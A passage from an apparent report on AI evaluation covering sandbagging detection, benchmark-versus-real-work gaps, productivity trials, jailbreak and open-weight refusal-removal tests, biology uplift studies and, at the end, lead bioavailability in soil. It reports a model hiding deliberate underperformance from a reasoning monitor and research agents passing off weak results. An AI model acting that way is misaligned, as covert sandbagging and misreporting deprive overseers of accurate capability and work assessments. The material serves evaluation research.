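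Examining a model's internal activity hasn't solved the problem either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors trained on this activity work better on some models than others and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception. Fine-tuning may recover a hidden ability without detecting the intent to hide it, as it did with many of the password-locked models.

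Developers also look for signs of intent in the chain of thought. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 dangerous-capability transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to hold back regularly without ever mentioning it, but thezvi doubts that this will stay true of more capable models.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support that doubt. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, this measures its ability to hide underperformance rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI still concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

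A weak monitor, like an unreliable verifier, raises the upper bound on the rate of underperformance that a clean result can support. If the monitor detects only 11% of cases, finding none in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts gives an upper bound of about 2.7%, compared with 0.3% for a perfect monitor.

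## From a test score to work that people can use

An agent can solve a benchmark task without cheating and still produce work that nobody can use. A coding benchmark's tests check only how the program behaves. The maintainers of a real project also expect documentation, new tests and code in the project's style, and the bug report the agent works from may mention none of these. Someone then has to review the proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it, and any fault the reviewer misses becomes a problem for the project's users.

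### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, none was ready to merge.

Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to maintain. One also had an error in its core function that the tests had missed.

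METR's own staff made these judgements. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

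Since reviewers reject some good work, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's work on 25% of issues, its adjusted rate is about 37%. Across the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

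Maintainers rejected some of the code because it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because it broke other parts of the program, and some because it didn't fix the bug. They would merge a barely larger share of Claude 4 Opus's attempts than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on code quality.

The agents had a single attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments, whereas a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. But the comparison favored the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Raghavendra and colleagues still found a gap in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, the models' scores on the engineers' checklist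 were 15 to 40 points below their scores on the tests.

Tests can also reject correct code, partly because, as OpenAI explains, maintainers often write them to check one particular change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding of many faulty tests among the hardest problems, because a test that would reject some correct programs may have been run only on incorrect ones.

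### Trials with working developers

A pull request may save its user time even if it needs repairs, though checking one that needs no repairs can still take hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured the time directly. Its 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools.

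Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The leading models of the time could solve roughly half the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a good benchmark score didn't guarantee faster developers. But this was a small trial of early-2025 tools, and developers who know a project that well have less to gain from help.

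METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean developers were faster with AI. Both follow-up intervals include zero, and METR calls these data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Many also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

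A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take five hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts her total from 95 hours to 41. If she submits only the first seven tasks to the trial, the measured effect is zero.

METR therefore thinks that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Surveys can't easily supply the true figure. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondents reported that AI tools had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubts that the gain was this large. The developers in the original trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

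### What a success rate means to a user

On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A manager who needs the model to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect it to handle tasks of about half an hour, not five hours.

The drop is steep because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so even a modestly higher success rate requires much shorter tasks. Putting the two horizons into METR's curve gives 4 = (289/27)^β, so β is about 0.58. The same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds.

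The 99% figure of 7 seconds is hardly believable, since the model can reliably do many tasks that take a person longer. The figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve and a few failures on easy tasks. A buyer who needs 99% reliability should test the model on a large number of short tasks like her own, because the published horizons don't show which of them it can do that reliably.

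Long jobs are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 independent steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. To reach 80%, it needs to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

Checking along the way helps a great deal. If the agent notices 80% of its errors and tries each of those steps once more, its success rate per step becomes

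0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and it completes 0.988^20, or 79%, of the jobs. This assumes that it never mistakes a correct step for an error and that a failed step does no damage. Some errors also make later steps fail, while others turn out not to matter, so the calculation is only a rough guide to a real project.

### When does delegating save time?

The success rate that makes an agent worth using depends on how long a person takes to check its work. Let H be the time she would need to do the task herself, D the time to write the instructions, C the time to check the result, and p the agent's success rate. Assume for now that her check is always right, that she redoes failed work from scratch, and that she can do something else while the agent runs.

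1. She always spends D + C.
2. With probability 1 − p, the work is wrong and she spends another H.
3. Her expected time is therefore D + C + (1 − p)H.
4. This is less than H when

p > (D + C) / H

Delegating a one-hour task that takes five minutes to explain and ten minutes to check saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 30 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 58% of the time. If explaining and checking together take as long as doing the task, delegation can't save time even with a perfect agent.

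Most checks miss something. If a share m of the failures gets past her, and each of those eventually costs L to put right, the average cost of a failure changes from H to (1 − m)H + mL. The agent then saves time when

p > 1 − (H − D − C) / ((1 − m)H + mL)

The table applies this to the one-hour task, assuming that an undetected error costs 20 hours of later work.

| Check | Failures missed | Break-even success rate |
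|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 25% |
| 30 minutes | None | 58% |
| 10 minutes | One in ten | 74% |
| No check | All | 95% |

Missing one failure in ten raises the break-even rate from 25% to 74%. In this example, a slower check that catches every failure is worth the extra time. The calculation is somewhat biased against the agent because it assumes that the person never makes mistakes. A full comparison would count hers too.

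It also assumes that failed work is worthless. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of the 15 pull requests it reviewed in 2025, compared with the 78 minutes the maintainers had spent on each task. If that estimate leaves out the time to write instructions and review the code, delegation would have saved time if those two steps took less than 36 minutes in total. An agent whose work is never ready to merge can still be worth using. But METR's repair times are rough and subjective, and a developer who has to understand unfamiliar code before repairing it could easily use up the 36 minutes.

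### More code and the same reviewers

A company can produce far more code with AI than its staff have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

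Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only 12% in older ones, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The trial by Becker and colleagues used mature projects, which may be part of the reason its developers gained nothing.

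The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Automated review made up much of the difference, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

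People still reviewed carefully. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the total number of pull requests tripled, so the share with a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and there was much more code that nobody had commented on.

So far, there is no sign that this has caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse, because they miss outages and code that will be hard to change later. The true value of L, the loss from an undetected error, may take years to become clear. The company is also an unusually favourable case, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

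Not all other projects have reduced human review in this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code.

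### From code to released software

Merged code is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what happened next. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, had these effects:

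| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The pattern was similar within one generation. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. To see what this implies, give both equal weight, keep human effort fixed, and multiply the output from the previous stage by x. The stage's own output is then multiplied by

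(½x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the incoming work raises the stage's output by 21%. Increasing the work without limit raises output by only 26%, because people can't review or launch more than that. In this simplified case, a better code-writing agent would add almost nothing, while one that could do some of the review might add a lot.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where some of the largest gains could be.

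### Work that no test can grade

Research has no automated test for whether a question was worth asking or whether the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

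The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness gave much the same result.

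Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach to it. But the agents had some access to the authors' standards, because automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Better verification would not have been enough here, because the agents also needed to act on the criticism.

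### When users do better than the test

People can also get more from a model than its test score suggests, because they choose suitable tasks, supply information the test left out and correct the agent as it works. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of correction using OSWorld's desktop tasks. When an agent failed, a simulated user either told it only that it had failed or explained what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times.

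| Model | One attempt | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

With explanations, Kimi 2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5 and passed Claude's single-attempt score. A buyer who compared only the single-attempt scores would expect a much larger difference between the models than a patient user would find. However, the simulated user could see information from the grader, while a real user has to notice the mistakes herself.

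The software that people use may also be better than the evaluator's. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in practical coding during 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex, which METR doesn't use in its tests. SWE Atlas suggests that the harness alone accounts for only part of this. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% in Codex and 38.0% in a minimal harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.9% in Claude Code and 38.9% in the minimal one. But each SWE Atlas task contains only one instruction from the user, so these scores leave out the back-and-forth that the products make easier.

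Some developers using these tools now produce a large amount of work. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public Codex repository and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated those hours, so the figures are uncertain. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this means researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

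Neither company's figures show how much time people spent guiding and correcting the agents. The break-even calculation should include that time as well as the time spent on the first check. If each round of feedback takes ten minutes, a user who needs five rounds spends 50 minutes on a task she could have done herself in an hour.

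## From a test score to a hazard: access, safeguards and user skill

A model that scores high on a test of dangerous knowledge leads to harm only if someone who intends harm can access it, get it to help and use that help successfully. Even then, the model has added little if that person could have done the same with a search engine.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn these conditions into a calculation. For each kind of attack,

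expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. An exposure factor then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers and lower for one that only approved customers can use. It can be above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download, copy and alter.

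Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small firms' networks, 2% succeed, and each success costs the firm $100,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. A new public model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, so the expected harm rises by $4 million, to $6 million. If the developer had served only approved customers, with an exposure factor of 0.1, the model would have added $400,000.

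A test score can help to estimate the 4%, but not how many people will try, how much damage they will do or how often they succeeded before. Anterola and colleagues describe their exposure factors as illustrative assumptions, and for biology they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### Three versions of a model

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards, without them, or after altering it as an attacker might.

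| Version tested | What the result estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What someone could get if the safeguards failed | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Served model with safeguards | What customers can get now, including dishonest ones | Stolen weights and later failures of the safeguards |
| Open weights, altered by the tester | What others could get with similar skill and money | Better methods that appear after release |

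GPT-6 Astra illustrates how much access can matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it Critical in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety plan, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, although OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of those flaws in training. According to OpenAI, the published results reflect the access given to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for security work, not the default version.

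Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, the public version of the model was for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems and would not create exploits. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities. Ordinary customers therefore shouldn't expect the performance behind the Critical rating.

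A dishonest customer might still get some of it if the safeguards fail. OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal training. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, at least one of 20 attempts would do so 83% of the time. For this reason, some of OpenAI's other tests count a defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, which is the pass^k measure applied to defence.

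OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, while the product adds classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often attackers would succeed against the product. An attacker who gets past the model's refusal may also get a useless answer.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judges that the model has not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment shows how much the safeguards need to prevent, but estimating what customers can get from the served version requires a separate test.

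### How refusals change a biology score

OpenAI gave Astra four written tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model refused some questions, OpenAI reports each score twice, once counting refusals as failures and once as successes. The expert reference is a strong human expert's score, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Expert reference |
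|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The result on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers what people usually learn only by doing the work, depends on the scoring rule. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that the model refused or didn't fully answer. Leaving out those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses this method. The method assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be untrue if those were harder.

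Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper estimate for a hazard test. On that basis, Astra scores above the expert reference on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. OpenAI calls this a precaution and says that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

A helpful-only model avoids much of this guesswork, but it doesn't always score higher. OpenAI gave both Astra and a helpful-only version three new tests of biological prediction. The helpful-only version did better on two and worse on one, and neither version reached OpenAI's warning level on any of them. Refusals probably weren't what limited Astra's scores on those tests.

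### Expert scores and novice hands

The virology test looks especially alarming because Astra scored more than twice the 22.1% average of the 36 virologists who took it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar expert average, 21.1%, for the questions in a later version of the test that don't need images.

The test is difficult partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. But virologists who get most of these questions wrong can still do laboratory work, so the test must leave out much of what that work requires.

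Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that work directly. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

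The participants received goals but no instructions. The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a research virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

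Some of the other results favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each of the 22 steps except the last one in assembling DNA.

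### What the trial can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't measure the ratio between the groups precisely. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

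The trial is more informative about the completion rate itself. The Wilson interval for four successes in 77 is about 2% to 13%, so mid-2025 models clearly didn't enable most novices to finish this work in eight weeks. That is reassuring if very few people would try, but less so if many would, because raising each person's chance of success from 3% to 6% adds 0.6 expected successes among 20 people and 300 among 10,000.

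After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a threefold increase is unlikely.

Small gains at each stage of a long project can multiply into a large one. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely at each of five stages, it makes success in the whole project 5.4 times as likely. But the trial doesn't show this. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the models were least useful for assembling DNA, which everyone had to finish.

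The percentages don't directly apply to someone working alone. He would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, and combine the steps into one project, while the participants did them as separate tasks. But he could also spend longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, which the trial did not allow.

The models have improved since mid-2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with a model, since they would already have the skills the novices lacked.

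### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Written tests give the model a precise question in expert language. A novice using the model has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

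Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

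Other studies also suggest that models help more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but did worse than the models alone. Much of the gain on such tasks could come from copying a model's correct answer, a shortcut that does not exist at a laboratory bench.

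Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller laboratory trial with ten novices. Those with access to models tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial of that size could easily miss a large effect.

Trained people may gain more because they can recognise a bad answer. In tests Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on written plans when they used a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out. The result therefore suggests that models help experts plan, but whether they help experts in the laboratory is unknown.

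### When anyone can alter the model

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the changes an attacker could feasibly make.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

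On one test of dangerous biology, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed nearly all of the hazard from an attacker who could fine-tune it.

Even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, however, fell short of experts on questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one, where it was a point ahead. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, where the released model had not been refusing requests. OpenAI judged that o3 was below its High capability level in both fields and considered these results when deciding to release gpt-oss.

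These figures are still not a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of training examples and simple harnesses, and they acknowledge that an attacker might find better methods. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio's separate tests likewise put the fine-tuned model roughly level with o3. The conclusion applies to one model from 2025 and may not hold for stronger open models.

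Refusal training makes a model less likely to use its dangerous knowledge, while filtering dangerous material out of the training data can reduce how much of that knowledge it has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch after removing about 8% to 9% of the documents, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within several hundred steps.

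Filtering can therefore make dangerous knowledge much harder to extract. But the filtered models could still use relevant information if someone supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues measured only answers to written questions, and they had to discard many items from a standard test because a model can do well on it without the relevant knowledge. For example, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%.

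The amount of filtering probably matters too. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it halved several sets of biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

### Compared with what?

Hong and colleagues compared access to models with access to the internet alone, which measures the combined effect of the models available in mid-2025. The marginal risk of one new release is the risk it adds to that from everything already available, including other models. A new model could help novices much more than a search engine does and still add no risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

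Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates how much it added to what other open models could do.

Relying on marginal risk alone can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each of ten new open models scores 3 points higher than the best one before it. No single release looks important, but the last model scores 30 points higher than the best model before the series. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

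### Should evaluators test the unrestricted model or the product?

The argument for testing the product is that it is the only version most people can use. A hazard score from the unrestricted model could lead a developer to impose limits that do more harm than they prevent. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

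The argument for testing the unrestricted model is that safeguards can fail and weights can leak. Suppose a model causes $1 million of expected harm a year with its safeguards working, but would cause $500 million if thieves published its weights. Even a 1% annual chance of that adds about $5 million of expected harm, five times as much as ordinary use, so testing only the safeguarded product would miss most of the risk.

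Results from unrestricted models also give early warning. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap holds, what a closed model can do without safeguards today may be available to anyone within about a year.

If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer should test the unrestricted version first, because its score determines how much the safeguards and security need to prevent. If the unrestricted model can't give dangerous help under strong elicitation, how well it refuses matters much less. If it can, the developer also has to attack the served version to check whether the safeguards are good enough. If the weights are open, the developer should test a version with the refusals removed, since an attacker can remove them.

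## How soil, waste, drug and petroleum assessment separate total from extractable amounts

A chemist can measure all the lead in a garden's soil, but a child who swallows some of the soil absorbs only part of the lead in it. The rest stays inside mineral grains and passes through the body. A regulator who looks only at the total may order an expensive clean-up of fairly harmless soil, while one who underestimates the absorbed part may leave dangerous soil in place. Waste regulators, drug makers and oil companies also have to distinguish how much of a substance a material contains from how much will come out of it. AI evaluators can copy only some of their methods.

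### Lead in soil

In toxicology, bioavailability is the share of a swallowed dose that gets through the gut wall. For lead, relative bioavailability (RBA) compares this share with the share absorbed from an easily dissolved form, such as lead acetate. Bioaccessibility is the share that dissolves in simulated digestive fluid and that the body could therefore absorb.

The direct way to measure RBA is to feed the soil to animals. In *Estimation of Relative Bioavailability of Lead in Soil and Soil-Like Materials*, Casteel, Weis and colleagues (2006) gave young pigs either contaminated soil or lead acetate twice a day for 15 days, then compared the lead in their blood, livers, kidneys and bones. RBA is the ratio of the doses that have the same effect. If 100 micrograms of lead from soil raise a pig's blood lead as much as 60 micrograms from lead acetate, the soil's RBA is 60%.

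These tests are slow and expensive, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prefers a laboratory test for most sites. EPA's *Method 1340 In Vitro Bioaccessibility Assay for Lead in Soil* (2017) has four main steps:

1. Dry the soil and keep the particles smaller than 150 micrometres, the size that sticks to children's hands.
2. Put 1 gram in 100 millilitres of an acidic glycine solution at pH 1.5 and 37 °C.
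3. Rotate the bottle for an hour, filter the liquid and measure its lead.
4. Repeat the test if extraction and filtering took more than 90 minutes, or if the pH moved by more than 0.5.

The result is called in vitro bioaccessibility (IVBA):

IVBA = (lead concentration in the liquid × volume of liquid) / (lead concentration in the soil × mass of soil)

EPA converts IVBA into RBA with a straight line fitted to 19 samples that it had tested both ways. EPA's *Validation Assessment of In Vitro Lead Bioaccessibility Assay for Predicting Relative Bioavailability* (2009) gives the line, with both quantities as fractions:

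RBA = 0.878 × IVBA − 0.028

The line accounts for about 92% of the variation in the pig results, and the laboratory test costs 5% to 10% as much as the pig test. EPA's *Guidance for Sample Collection for In Vitro Bioaccessibility Assay* (2021) confirms the formula and adds a version for percentages, where the last number is 2.8. EPA corrected its *Standard Operating Procedure for an In Vitro Bioaccessibility Assay* (2017) less than three months after issuing it because the text mixed fractions and percentages.

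### One soil, three amounts

Laboratories check their work with a reference soil from Montana, NIST 2710a. Digesting it in strong acid gives 5,100 milligrams of lead per kilogram. Seven laboratories that ran the stomach-acid test on it extracted an average of 3,440.

1. One gram of the soil contains 5.1 milligrams of lead. The test dissolves 3.44 milligrams, so IVBA is 3.44/5.1, or 67.5%.
2. RBA is 0.878 × 0.675 − 0.028 = 0.565, or 56.5%.
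3. EPA's model of childhood exposure assumes that children absorb 50% of the lead in drinking water. They should therefore absorb 0.565 × 50%, or about 28%, of the lead in this soil.

| Amount | Lead (mg per kg of soil) |
|---|---|
| Total, by acid digestion | 5,100 |
| Dissolved in simulated stomach acid | 3,440 |
| Absorbed by a child (estimate) | 1,440 |

The "total" also depends on the procedure. *Arsenic, cadmium, lead, antimony bioaccessibility and relative bioavailability* (Kastury, Besedin and colleagues, 2024) gives a certified value of 5,520 for the same soil, higher than the total from the digestion that EPA specifies, which leaves some lead behind. Using 5,520 as the total lowers IVBA to 62%, but the estimate of absorbed lead hardly changes (1,433 instead of 1,440) because it depends mostly on the amount dissolved.

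The estimate of absorbed lead is much less certain than the amount dissolved. EPA says the line gives a typical value, and a particular soil may be above or below it. A curve that fitted the 19 samples slightly better would put this soil's RBA at 58% instead of 56.5%, so the choice of formula matters little here. The larger assumption is that children absorb lead from soil as young pigs do. A meal can also change how much lead a person absorbs. *Experimental determination of the oral bioavailability and bioaccessibility of lead particles* (Deshommes, Tardif and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which adults absorbed about 26% of the lead in a soil on an empty stomach and 2.5% with breakfast.

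The conversion also applies only to lead. For arsenic, EPA uses RBA = 0.79 × IVBA + 0.03. Kastury and colleagues fed mice four samples of old mining waste and found an RBA of 74% to 119% for lead but under 5% for antimony.

### Soil treated with phosphate

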